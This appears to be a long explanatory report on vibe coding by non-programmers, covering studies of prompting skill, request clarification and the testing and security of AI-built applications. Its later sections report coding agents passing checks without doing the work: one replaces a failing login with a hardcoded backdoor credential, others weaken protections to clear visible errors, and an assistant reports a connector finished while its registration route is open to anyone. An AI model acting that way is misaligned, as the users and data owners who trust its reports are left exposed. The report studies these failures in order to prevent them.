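They conclude that almost anybody can vibe code if somebody tests the result thoroughly. They also list as a strength that the application enforces all the requested rules, but their own test with birth dates contradicts this. The teacher tested how the application behaved and did not need to read code to notice a pupil born in the future. But a computer scientist supplied the technical passages for her and checked the database design. He also built an Access version from the same request in about four hours, a sixth of the time they spent on testing, though his version would have needed testing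 too.

Clinicians have similar needs that are too specialised for a company to serve. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that draws up a timetable for a patient taking several medicines after an operation. They propose matching the checks to the use. For a personal tool that involves no patient data and does not affect clinical decisions, the clinician's own testing is the main safeguard. If a department relies on the tool, a second person should review its logic and a named person should maintain it. They would not use vibe coding without technical help for anything whose failure could harm a patient. The teacher's trips application was also meant for colleagues, so by this standard it needed a second reviewer, which it had.

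### Which skills help when the code is hidden

Thorgeirsson and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, tested 100 university students on a platform that resembled commercial vibe-coding products but hid the code completely. About half were studying engineering or technology. All had taken an introductory computer science course, had used language models for programming and spoke advanced English. The platform used Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

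Each student explored a working application to learn what to build, because students could have pasted a written description into the prompt. A display showed how many of the application's features they had tried. In one task they had to get the model to rebuild an application, and in another to add features to one. Both tasks used realistic applications, such as a meal planner, that eight outside experts had helped choose. For a third task, the researchers made a toy application with deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model could not guess from familiar names what the application should do. A grader scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

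The students also took a 12-question computer science test not tied to any programming language and a 16-question test of general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to an educated non-expert. The table shows how these scores correlated with the quality of the applications, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Correlation with application score | After allowing for general reasoning |
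|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | .39 | .28 |
| Writing | .29 | .19 (not statistically significant) |
| General reasoning | .35 | |

Computer science and writing together accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, so most of the differences between students had other causes. Computer science explained 12.5% of the total variation beyond what writing explained, and writing explained 5.9% beyond what computer science explained.

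Nobody could see the code, so students who knew more computer science cannot have done better because they could read it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that these students may be better at breaking a problem into parts, or may know more precise words for what they want. Practice with AI does not seem to be the reason, because more frequent users of language models did somewhat worse (r = −.26). Clearer prompts went with better applications (r = .48), and differences in the prompts could account for about half the link between writing skill and results. Writing skill mattered about as much for the toy application as for adding features, although the researchers had expected it to matter most for the toy application, which a model could not guess.

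The study shows correlations, so it cannot establish that taking a computer science course would make someone better at vibe coding. It also included nobody who, like the Romanian teacher, had never taken one. The task was easier than usual in one respect, because the students could compare their work with a finished application. Even so, they earned only 45% of the available marks on average, and several ran out of time close to a correct solution. Newer models would probably raise the scores and might make skill matter less, because they are better at interpreting vague prompts.

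### What people do about the faults

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Among the non-developers, 65% vibe coded for hobbies and 28% for work, while 69% of the professionals did so for work.

All the groups tended to agree that the AI's code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it sometimes looked correct but behaved incorrectly. When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of finding the fault themselves. They were also more likely to say that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

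Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception-action gap, in which people know the risks but differ in their ability to act on them. Their data only partly fit this description, because the groups did not differ significantly in how often they ran code without checking it or in how far they trusted code they did not fully understand. The data are also self-reported, and respondents may mean different things by "checking". For example, someone who cannot read code can try out the buttons and honestly report having checked it.

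Much of the difference may come from practice. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding and how much time they spent on each kind of coding, people's group no longer predicted what they did. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked AI's code more often. If programming by hand keeps people checking, professionals who give it up may come to behave more like the non-developers. But Fawzy and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they did not follow anyone through such a change.

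There is even less evidence on how the software turns out. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) searched for publications up to 9 September 2026 and analysed 266, of which 76 were peer-reviewed. Only 146 dealt directly with people vibe coding, and 58 of those were empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Most of the others were accounts of personal experience, opinion pieces or summaries of other work.

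Most of the comparable sources reported that people worked faster in the short term but the software was harder to maintain in the long term. The reviewers rated the evidence for both findings as weak because some sources reported the opposite. They rated the evidence for a few other findings, including those on long-term quality, as moderate. The effects on speed and maintenance could still be large, but a company deciding whether to let its staff vibe code has little evidence beyond its own trials.

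### Two forecasts about code

In early 2023 Matt Welsh, now at Palantir, published *The End of Programming*, which predicted that AI systems would replace most conventional software. Welsh expects people to instruct computers as they instruct each other, without listing the steps, as when someone asks a friend to pick up some grapefruit at the shop. He told *Communications of the ACM* that for some tasks there is no program to write. People have language models summarise articles every day, for example, though nobody could write down an algorithm for doing it.

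In a milder version of this forecast, AI still generates code as an intermediate product, but people rarely read it, as happened with machine code. Nick Baumann, a product manager at the coding-agent company Cline, argues from that history. Programmers fiercely resisted Fortran when it appeared in 1957, but accepted it once it proved far better than assembly language, a readable form of machine code. He warns against dismissing vibe coding the way earlier generations dismissed such advances.

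The software consultancy Thoughtworks takes the opposite view. Its essay *Is a codeless future an illusion?* argues that a request for a complex business system must specify which data are valid, what happens when two operations collide and what to do after each kind of error. A request with no ambiguity left is as exact as source code and, in the essay's view, is source code. Engineers also need the code to look for security flaws and find out why a system failed. Thoughtworks notes that people previously predicted that COBOL, the "fourth-generation languages" of the 1980s and later tools that generated programs from diagrams would end the need for code.

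Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company, expects programming to change but not to end. Each earlier advance made some skills obsolete, and the number of programmers then grew. He thinks people who know more about software will get more out of the new tools, which fits the ETH Zürich results.

The failed predictions are weak evidence, because none of those tools could accept ordinary language. Thoughtworks has a stronger argument about precision, and Dijkstra would have agreed with it. But that argument applies only to requests that specify every detail, and few people need to make such requests. The Romanian teacher needed to be precise only where a different choice would have mattered to her. She cared which students could join a trip but had no reason to care how the program arranged its files.

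Baumann's comparison has a different weakness. Programmers could stop reading machine code because the Fortran text determined what the program computed. An English request leaves part of what the program does unspecified, however good the model is.

### Could one discard the code?

Anyone who loses a compiled program but still has the source can compile it again. If code is becoming an intermediate product, people should also be able to delete the code, keep the description and have a model write the program again.

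This already comes close to working for small programs with a careful description. Someone could have deleted any of the six versions that got full marks in Mehta's experiment and within minutes had a replacement that met the full specification.

The trips application would be harder to replace. AI Studio had added things that nobody requested, including columns for each student's age and whether they had paid. The testers found these useful, but a new version might not have them. If someone fixed the birth dates, a new version could bring the fault back unless they had also added the correction to the request. The request asks for an Access program but leaves the layout of the tables to AI Studio, so a new version might also arrange the records differently and be unable to open the school's existing ones.

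Writing a better description afterwards, from the working program, is possible but difficult. The ETH Zürich students did roughly this when they rebuilt an application they had just explored. They averaged 46%, with little time and an older model. A current agent could do much better, especially if it explored the application itself, but it could still miss a rule that applies only once a year.

The answer therefore depends on the software. Code for a quick prototype or a script that will run once is already an intermediate product, and few people would miss it. Code that people use for years contains many decisions recorded nowhere else, so Thoughtworks is right that it has to be kept. People still might not have to read much of it, because they could ask a model what the code does and look only at the lines that matter for a particular dispute or failure.

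Welsh's example implies an exception. When a program sends an article to a language model and displays the summary, its code shows the instructions it sends but not what the summary will leave out, so even the complete code is not an exact record of what that part of the program does.

The teacher could make her code disposable by adding every correction to the request, along with every unrequested feature she wanted to keep. But she would then have to check each new version from the beginning. If each check takes 24 hours, keeping the code is easier, unless a machine can repeat the checks.

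## Making a request that leaves less to guess

Someone asks a language model for a program that will "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri uses this example to show that even a two-word request can have an intent gap. A person sending one letter to each customer needs the first result, while a person looking for customers who ordered only once needs the second. A typical model writes a line of Python that keeps one copy and doesn't mention the other interpretation.

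Trying the program may not reveal the problem either, because both readings give the same result for any list without repeats. A user who tests the program on [5, 6, 7] will be satisfied. Only the user knows which reading is right, and the several ways to get that knowledge into the program differ mainly in how much work they leave to the user.

### Adding facts and changing words

The obvious way to leave less to guess is to put more into the request. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined 1,749 requests by 80 students who had each completed one programming course. For each problem, the students saw a few inputs with the correct outputs and described in words a function that would produce them. A leading model of early 2023 wrote the function, and students could try again if it failed.

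One function had to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student wrote that the function should multiply each item's quantity by its price, add the results and multiply by one plus the tax rate. For six eggs at $0.99, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves at $3.50, with 7% tax, this gives 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next version of the function passed every test.

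Experienced programming teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that each problem needed. A student's final request succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all of them and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The 40% figure overstates how well incomplete requests work, since some succeeded only because the student had copied the expected answers into the text or because the function's name supplied the missing clue.

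Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in the requests with synonyms and ran both versions on newer models. Correcting a student's unusual terms did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong words made the results worse, such as "set" for "list" or "print" for "return", but these words mean different things in Python, so the swap changed the request's meaning as well as its style.

Many students reworded anyway. When students' edits led back to a result they had already seen, they eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% when they avoided such loops. Harder problems probably account for part of that difference. Still, three quarters of the edits inside the loops only rephrased facts already in the request, usually while another fact was missing. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), which covers the same experiment, mentions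 one participant who succeeded on the 32nd attempt and another who gave up after 26.

Some evidence points the other way. In *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks*, Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite 164 short programming problems in basic and in advanced English and then solve them. The advanced versions led to more correct code, with a small difference for Claude Sonnet 4 (88.4% against 85.4%) and a larger one for Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.5% against 69.5%). But simplifying a text can also remove information. In the paper's sample problem, the basic version replaces "returns 'True'" with "says 'True'", which is similar to the swap of "print" for "return" that did harm in the student requests.

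The user's native language can matter too. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, gave seven models, most of them now old, the same problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Among the commercial models, the gap between the best and worst language ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the collection of problems. Translation improved results on two collections. On the third, which had longer problems often told as stories, translating into English made the commercial models' results worse. Someone like the Romanian teacher therefore can't count on better results from writing in English.

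Typing an extra sentence takes seconds, but the user first has to notice that it is needed. The students could use failed tests to look for the missing clue. People who want a program for their own use seldom have a list of correct outputs, and they tend to leave out what seems obvious, as Miller's file clerks did.

### Examples, and how TiCoder chooses them

An example can settle a detail that is hard to put into words. Adding "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4]" to the request rules out keeping one copy of the 2. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of examples in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, using a version of GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. Including one example in the request raised the share solved at the first attempt from 67% to 78%, and including every available example raised it to 81%. The programs were graded on the same examples,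 so almost one in five failed even when the model had been given all of them. It is therefore worth running a program on any example included in the request.

The example must distinguish between the possible readings, so a user who hasn't noticed the ambiguity is unlikely to choose one that does. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that finds such examples automatically.

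The user starts by describing a function. A language model then writes several candidate programs, along with several tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test and gives each test a score. If p candidates pass the test and f fail it, the score is

s = min(p, f) / max(p, f).

The score is 1 when the test splits the candidates in half and 0 when they all pass or all fail. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test, and the user says whether its proposed output is right. TiCoder discards every candidate that contradicts the answer, then repeats this with the rest. An even split removes half the candidates whichever answer the user gives, and at that rate seven answers would reduce 100 candidates to one.

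Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose the model has written three programs:

| What the program does | [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Lists each shared number once | [2, 3] | [2] |
| Keeps every item of the first list that is also in the second | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| Adds an item for every matching pair | [2, 3] | [2, 2, 2, 2] |

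For the lists without repeats, a test with the proposed output [2, 3] scores 0 because all three programs pass it. For the lists with repeats, a test with the proposed output [2, 2] scores ½ because one program passes and two fail. The user in Lahiri's example rejects [2, 2], so TiCoder discards the program that keeps every item. The program that counts matching pairs remains, because the user has said only that [2, 2] is wrong. In another version of TiCoder, the user types the correct output, and typing [2] would leave only the program that lists each number once.

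Fakhoury and colleagues tried both versions on 15 programmers. Nine were from academia, although Lahiri's article calls the group professional developers. For each task, participants saw five short programs, a correct one and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5, and had to say which, if any, was correct. Everyone did one task without TiCoder, one after answering yes or no to two tests, and one after typing the outputs for two tests.

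Participants judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with yes-or-no questions, which also left them reporting much less mental effort. When they typed the outputs, they judged correctly 64% of the time, but the study was so small that this improvement could be due to chance. The time they took did not differ significantly.

One task shows why typing the output was riskier. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. Among those who had to supply the output, half typed 3, which led TiCoder to discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if a test had proposed it, so the 84% depends partly on which tests participants saw.

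Each percentage rests on only 15 judgements about functions a few lines long. The researchers also made sure that the five programs included a correct one and that the tests would remove one or two of the faulty ones. Participants worked from somebody else's description and could ask an interviewer what it meant, so the study measured how well they recognised a program that matched a description, not how well they could work out what they wanted themselves. Someone who cannot program could easily answer the question about [2, 2], but everyone in the study could program.

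The method is harder to use on larger programs. A single test of the school-trips application would involve a made-up school with classes, students and payments, and the user would have to work out what should happen to all of them. Lahiri also notes that producing many alternative versions of a large program is expensive.

### Having the model ask

A question in words can address matters that a single example of input and output cannot, such as who may see the payments. Models ask too few of these questions when left to decide whether to ask. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming problems, each with a list of the questions that needed asking. GPT-5.5, set to reason briefly and allowed up to five questions per problem, asked only 15% of the listed questions. Of the questions it asked, 59% were on a list.

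CONTRA applies TiCoder's idea to questions. A model drafts many questions, each with two plausible answers, and removes those the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two groups produce different results and at least two of the three programs in each group agree. For the duplicates request, "Should one copy stay?" would pass this check because the two answers give different lists for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. "Should I use a loop?" would fail because the user would get the same list either way.

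With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, and half of the questions it asked were needed. This more than doubled the number of needed questions it asked, but it still missed most of them, and each question it considered could require six programs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions often failed to improve results or even made them worse, because the answers added irrelevant material to the context. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

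Larger jobs leave more to ask about. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A language model played the client and answered the coding agent's questions from a complete list of requirements. The agent could ask any number of questions before it started programming, but none afterwards. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test.

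| | Initial request only | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The initial requests were better than the 6% suggests. The tests depended on details such as how to start the program and what form its output should take, and a real client might have accepted other choices. But that does less to explain why Luna scored 26 points lower after asking questions than it did with the full requirements. Some of that gap comes from questions the agents never asked, and some from answers they misunderstood. When Li and colleagues quizzed nine models on requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got between 3% and 6% of the requirements wrong. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

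The drawback of this method is that the user has to answer questions. The simulated client never got tired or said "I don't know", so real clients would probably benefit less from it.

### Keeping one description

After a long exchange of questions and corrections, what the user wants is scattered through the conversation, and the code may be the only complete record of it. Plainbook keeps that record in words instead. It is a version of the computational notebook, a document that scientists use to combine code with its results. In *Plainbook*, de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026) describe how one of them prepared computational notebooks for a university committee by writing a precise description of each step and having an AI system write the code. The notebooks didn't keep the descriptions, so the other members, none of them computer scientists, could see the results but not how their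 colleague had reached them.

Plainbook shows a description of each step and hides the code unless someone asks for it. To change a calculation, the user edits the description, and a model updates the code. Plainbook also stores the code and instructs the model to change only what the new description requires. This avoids much of the risk, described earlier, that a program rewritten from scratch will differ in ways nobody requested.

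The steps always run from top to bottom, each starting from the data the previous one left. In ordinary notebooks, people can run steps in any order, and a deleted step can still affect the results, which is especially confusing for someone who cannot read the code. With a fixed order, users can inspect the data after any step, run a step on simplified data, or check that certain records remain after several steps of filtering.

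Keeping a description takes some discipline. A user who spots a mistake has to correct the description, which takes more thought than typing "no, the other way" into a chat. The description can still be ambiguous. A colleague who reads "remove duplicates" in a notebook may assume the wrong meaning, and would have to check the resulting numbers or try the step on a short list with a repeated entry to find out what it does.

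*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to existing code. The tool summarises a piece of code in plain language. The user types a rough instruction, and the tool marks the words it would add to or delete from the summary. The code changes only after the user approves or corrects this new wording. In the paper's example, a programmer asks for a list of users to be grouped by email domain, sees the proposed summary, and realises she should also specify the form of the result. Twenty developers felt they understood the code better and had more control over the changes. On a benchmark, though, the tool did about as well as giving the instruction directly, so the extra step mainly helps people see what they are approving.

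### Pointing at the thing to change

Some requests are easier to show than to describe. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, 18 participants, mostly data journalists, tried to write programs that reproduced maps from *The Washington Post*. With GitHub Copilot alone, nine finished within half an hour. All 18 finished when they could use menus and sliders that changed the map and its code together. The median time was 5 minutes 17 seconds with the menus and sliders alone and 7 minutes 11 seconds when participants also had a prompt box, although that difference could be due to chance.

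When participants had both menus and prompts, they made only 6% of their edits by prompt. The menus showed what they could change, so they only needed to recognise an option instead of finding words for it. Each click changed one thing, and they saw the effect at once. Prompts to Copilot could undo earlier work. When one participant asked for colours on a map that showed power plants as circles sized by capacity, the next version added the colours but lost the sizes.

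Prompts were most useful for repetitive work, such as giving a map layer for the 2020 election the same look as the one for 2024. Even then, people had to check the result. When one participant asked for a layer coloured by the Democratic lead, GPT-5 used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible and the participant did not notice the error, whereas someone who picks the column from a menu knows which one they chose.

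All the participants had experience with mapping or graphics software, so they were used to this way of working, but only 11 had ever programmed with a language model. In July 2026 the researchers gave a newer agent, Claude Code, their own written descriptions of the three maps, with screenshots. It completed two maps without further help and the third after two corrections, taking about 7 to 21 minutes per map. But the researchers had already written the descriptions, and pointing replaces that part of the work.

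Pointing also requires someone to have built the menus. The mapping tool has about 13,000 lines of code and makes only maps. When participants wanted a calculation that combined two layers, they had to try a prompt, because no menu offered it.

### Wishes that do not exist yet

All these methods assume that the user has a preference or can form one when asked, which is often true. Someone who has never thought about repeated numbers can look at [2, 2] and decide at once that it is wrong. But TiCoder can ask only about cases where its candidate programs differ. If all of them keep one copy of each number, showing the user a list with a repeat would not help it choose between them. And if the user has no opinion yet and guesses, TiCoder discards programs based on that guess.

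In the Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first message appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Some clients had probably known what they wanted all along and not thought to mention it, while others may have found out by seeing the work, but the timing alone cannot distinguish the two. The simulated client in Li and colleagues' experiment had every requirement from the start, so the experiment could not show how well agents cope with a client who is still deciding.

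People often find out what they want by looking at something. When the mapmakers could make any map they liked, they switched quickly between map types before adjusting the details of one. The Romanian teacher and her co-author likewise found a use for columns they had never requested.

If the first version of a program takes seven minutes, building it may be a better way to discover what one wants than answering questions in advance. Changing the program is harder once it holds a year of colleagues' records.

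## Finding faults in a program that appears to work

People who cannot read code can find faults in a program by using it, as the Romanian teacher did with the birth dates. But a program can save the wrong data, or let strangers do things they shouldn't be able to, without any sign on the screen.

### A discount that changes nothing

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping application to which a coding agent has added discount codes. A customer types SAVE20, clicks "Apply" and sees "Discount applied!" Suppose the cart holds $50 of goods. The function behind the button fetches the 50 from the browser's storage, multiplies it by 0.8 and gets 40. It then shows the message and ends without displaying or saving the 40, so the customer still owes $50.

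Anyone who looks at the total will catch this silent failure, but people can easily forget to look because the message makes checking seem unnecessary. A half-finished repair is harder to catch. If the agent adds code to display the new total but not to save it, the screen shows $40 until the customer reloads the page, and then $50 again.

Even the complete repair leaves a problem that testing the button once won't reveal. The function takes 20% off the stored total. Once it also saves the result, a second click on "Apply" discounts the total again, from $40 to $32, unless code elsewhere prevents it.

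### Five kinds of failure

Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the vibe-coding platform Lovable each build a schedule for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each application went through four scripted stages: a first version, a new feature, a reworking of the code and a change to an existing feature. They wrote down in advance how the applications should behave and checked them by hand after every stage. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system, and sorted them into five kinds.

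Sometimes the display did not match the data behind it. In all three image galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture, which a user can see at once by comparing the two. DeepSeek's shop needed a more specific test because its discount code VIP20 failed only when the cart contained a limited-edition item. A tester had to try the code on carts with and without such an item.

Rules also disappeared after later requests. The workshop schedule began with a rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot, and all three systems dropped the original rule, although the two were compatible. A user can find this fault by trying to book one speaker twice, but people have little reason to think of that when they have just asked for something else and the new feature works.

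A third kind of failure was an on-screen instruction that didn't work. The Claude and DeepSeek task boards had an area labelled "Move a card here to set aside", but dropping a card there had no effect, and only a separate button set cards aside. Users can catch this by following each label literally.

Other changes broke features that had worked before. When the task boards became whiteboards, the cards stopped showing whether a task was finished. In DeepSeek's version, a user who linked task A to B and then A to C ended up with links from A to C and from C to B. The second link appeared to work, so the user had to check the first one again to find the fault.

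The remaining failures concerned saving. Lovable's speaker list and schedule vanished when the page reloaded. The image galleries saved the user's favourites by position instead of by picture, so after a reload different pictures appeared as favourites. Reloading exposes both faults, though a user will spot the second only if they remember which pictures they chose.

The researchers found all of this by hand, using a written list of expectations. The number 23 is weak evidence of how often current models fail, because the study covered only twelve applications and stronger models have appeared since.

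### Checking a click against the code

The tool that Vir and colleagues built, FlowCheck, lets users state an expectation by pointing at the application. An overlay on the running program offers the sentence "When I take [action], these update: [component]". For the discount, the user clicks the "Apply" button and then the total. FlowCheck turns the clicks into a constraint:

P(w(total) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

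Here A is the user's action, w(total) means the program writes a value to the total, and 1 means this must happen every time. A 0 would mean it must never happen, as in the rule "applying a code must not change the number of items in the cart". The notation comes from probability, but so far the tool handles only 0 and 1.

FlowCheck then finds the function attached to the button. It uses CodeQL, a program for analysing code, to follow every route through the function, including both sides of each "if". The constraint fails if any route ends without writing to the total. In the broken shop, no route writes to the total.

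Because FlowCheck reads the code without running it, it gives the same answer every time and covers cases the user would never have tried. One of its test applications, modelled on Airbnb, updated the price only for bookings of up to four guests, so someone who tested it with two guests would have seen nothing wrong.

The user still has to state the expectation carefully. Read strictly, the constraint above would reject a correct shop, which leaves the total unchanged when the code is invalid. The user has to add a condition for that case, which the language allows. FlowCheck also checks where a value comes from, not what the arithmetic produces, so it would pass the shop that gives the discount twice, an error that a user with a calculator would be more likely to catch.

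For the main test, the researchers built four small applications modelled on well-known sites and wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each. They then had an agent plant 30 faults that broke about half of the constraints. FlowCheck flagged all 30 and raised no false alarms. The researchers also asked three language models to find the faults in the broken code, using three prompts of increasing detail. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 26 of the 30 with the most detailed prompt.

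The models were good at finding faults confined to a few lines. They more often missed faults on one branch of an "if", or cases where one button's code corrupted a value that another button needed. Sometimes a model noticed a planted fault but dismissed it. In one case, some products lacked a 99-item limit, and the model judged this "likely intentional".

The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had the list of constraints, and every planted fault broke one of them. The models had to work out what the applications were supposed to do. A missing limit might have been intentional, and one could not tell from the code alone. When the models wrote their own constraints for the Amazon-like shop before looking for faults, each found one or two more of the shop's seven faults.

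In its present form, FlowCheck would help few vibe coders. Its language could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures in the earlier study. It cannot handle the card that would not go into the archive, because programs implement dragging in too many different ways. FlowCheck works on web applications written in plain JavaScript but cannot fully check those made with React, a toolkit that creates the parts of a page while the program runs. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) found React among the most used technologies in the 9,041 vibe-coded applications they collected for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. Nobody has yet tested whether non-programmers can use FlowCheck.

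### Faults that ordinary use does not reveal

The discount shop keeps its total in the customer's browser, where anyone with a little know-how can edit it. If a real shop charged whatever total the browser sent, a customer could buy $50 of goods for $1. The owner could test the shop for weeks by shopping honestly and never find this fault.

Many web applications are vulnerable because the server doesn't check who is requesting data. The pages run in the visitor's browser and get their data from the server, but anyone can send the server a request without using the pages. Without that check, someone can get another customer's orders even if the page shows customers only their own. The fault is easy to miss because honest users still see the right data.

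To measure how common such faults are, Deng and colleagues took a random sample of 200 publicly accessible applications from their collection. AI agents searched the code and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Harmless probes of the live sites and a review by two of the researchers narrowed these to 1,186 vulnerabilities, or faults that an attacker could exploit. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. The most common type, a missing or incomplete check on who may do what, affected 64% of the applications.

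All the applications were open source and showed traces of Claude Code or Lovable, so the figures may not hold for other tools or for private software. No one audited comparable hand-written applications in the same way, so the study cannot show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Still, an owner who has only tested an application by using it should assume that it has security flaws.

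More than half of the vulnerabilities came from missing security rules that the user had not asked for, and their absence often made no visible difference. Another hundred arose when an agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one application, logging in produced an error, and instead of fixing it the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. Testing by use can make this worse, because the user complains that the login is broken, tries the next version, and takes a successful login as proof of the repair.

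A user can find some security faults by trying the right input. In one deployed application, the login function looked up the email address and let the person in, with a note in the code to add the password check later. An owner who always typed the correct password would not have noticed the fault, but typing a wrong one would have exposed it immediately.

### What a sentence in the request can prevent

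Deng and colleagues also tested whether a different request or model would have helped. They reconstructed 70 of the situations in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability and reran each task three times under each of eight set-ups. The baseline set-up gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write.

| Change from the starting point | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
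|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| "Ready for production" added to the prompt | 11.0% |
| Agent given a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| "Write well-structured code" added | 22.9% |
| "Review your changes" added | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production to the prompt cut the rate by more than half, while using a stronger model made no real difference. The detailed prompt did worst because, according to the researchers, the agent followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Adding facts to a request usually helps, but specifying a technical choice that the user does not understand can do harm.

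In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability came back, the agent had identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a comment or warning instead of fixing it. These warnings are worth reading, even if the reader has to ask someone else what they mean.

### A connector that anyone could join

Every's *I Vibe Coded a Security Risk* describes how its non-technical writer used Claude in early 2026 to build Tastemaker, an application that collects passages of writing a person admires and turns them into a style guide. It worked, and a handful of people used it. She then wanted to let users connect their own AI agents to it, so that the agents could fetch the guide while the users wrote.

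She was more careful than many people would be. She asked an experienced software engineer whether the idea was dangerous, then gave Claude his general advice and asked for the safe version. Claude built the connector, ran its checks and said the feature was done. She connected an agent, saw that it worked, and put the feature online.

Later she asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the code, expecting complaints about its structure. Instead it found that the connector's registration route was open to anyone. She had it shut down immediately. There was no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. Her test had shown that an agent could connect, but she had not thought to ask whether unauthorized people could too.

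The security firm Wiz found a worse fault in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had written none of the code. Anyone could read and change the site's database, which contained 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses (wiwi, 2026, *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*). An outsider could use the tokens to post as any agent on the site.

Larger scans suggest that many owners have made similar mistakes. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the security firm Crissy Field scanned 34,545 Lovable projects that keep their data in Supabase, a popular database service. On a first visit, 24,664 of them sent out database entries without requiring a login. Some of those entries were presumably meant for the public, such as product lists, but 7,403 projects sent out entries with email addresses. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential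 Data and Passwords* (2026) gives a similar count for apps built with Grok, though there too an app that needs no sign-in isn't necessarily leaking anything.

Data that looks private can also be invented. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes an exposed hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, one of many finds by the security firm RedAccess. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* points out that such finds are hard to confirm from outside, because an application may contain only placeholder data. RedAccess says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed that the exposure was real.

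The companies that sell these tools may not accept responsibility for faults. In 2025 a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed a critical fault in Lovable that had let outsiders read or change the databases of sites made with it. According to the entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the supplier disputes the listing, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Many customers chose Lovable because they could not build an application themselves, so they would struggle to check its database rules.

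### A procedure for testing by use

These steps need no knowledge of code. Use invented people and payments throughout.

1. Before asking for the program, write down what it should do and at least one thing it should refuse to do. Include a result worked out by hand, such as the price of a particular cart after a discount. Tell the agent that the program must be ready for production.
2. Try each feature and look at everything that should have changed, not just the message. Then do the same thing a second time.
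3. Reload the page, and check that everything is still there and still belongs to the right item.
4. Try what ought to fail: a wrong password, a double booking, one guest too many, a date typed in instead of picked from the calendar.
5. Ask for one new feature at a time and save a copy of the program first, as Ong and colleagues advise clinicians to do. Afterwards, repeat all the earlier tests. If the agent has just repaired a login, start with the wrong password.
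6. Before entering anyone's real details, sign out and try to open a private page by its address. Then create a second account and try to open something that belongs to the first. If either attempt succeeds, the program is not ready. If both fail, the server may still answer requests that bypass the pages, so ask someone who understands security to check who can read and change each kind of record, and keep other people's data out until they have.

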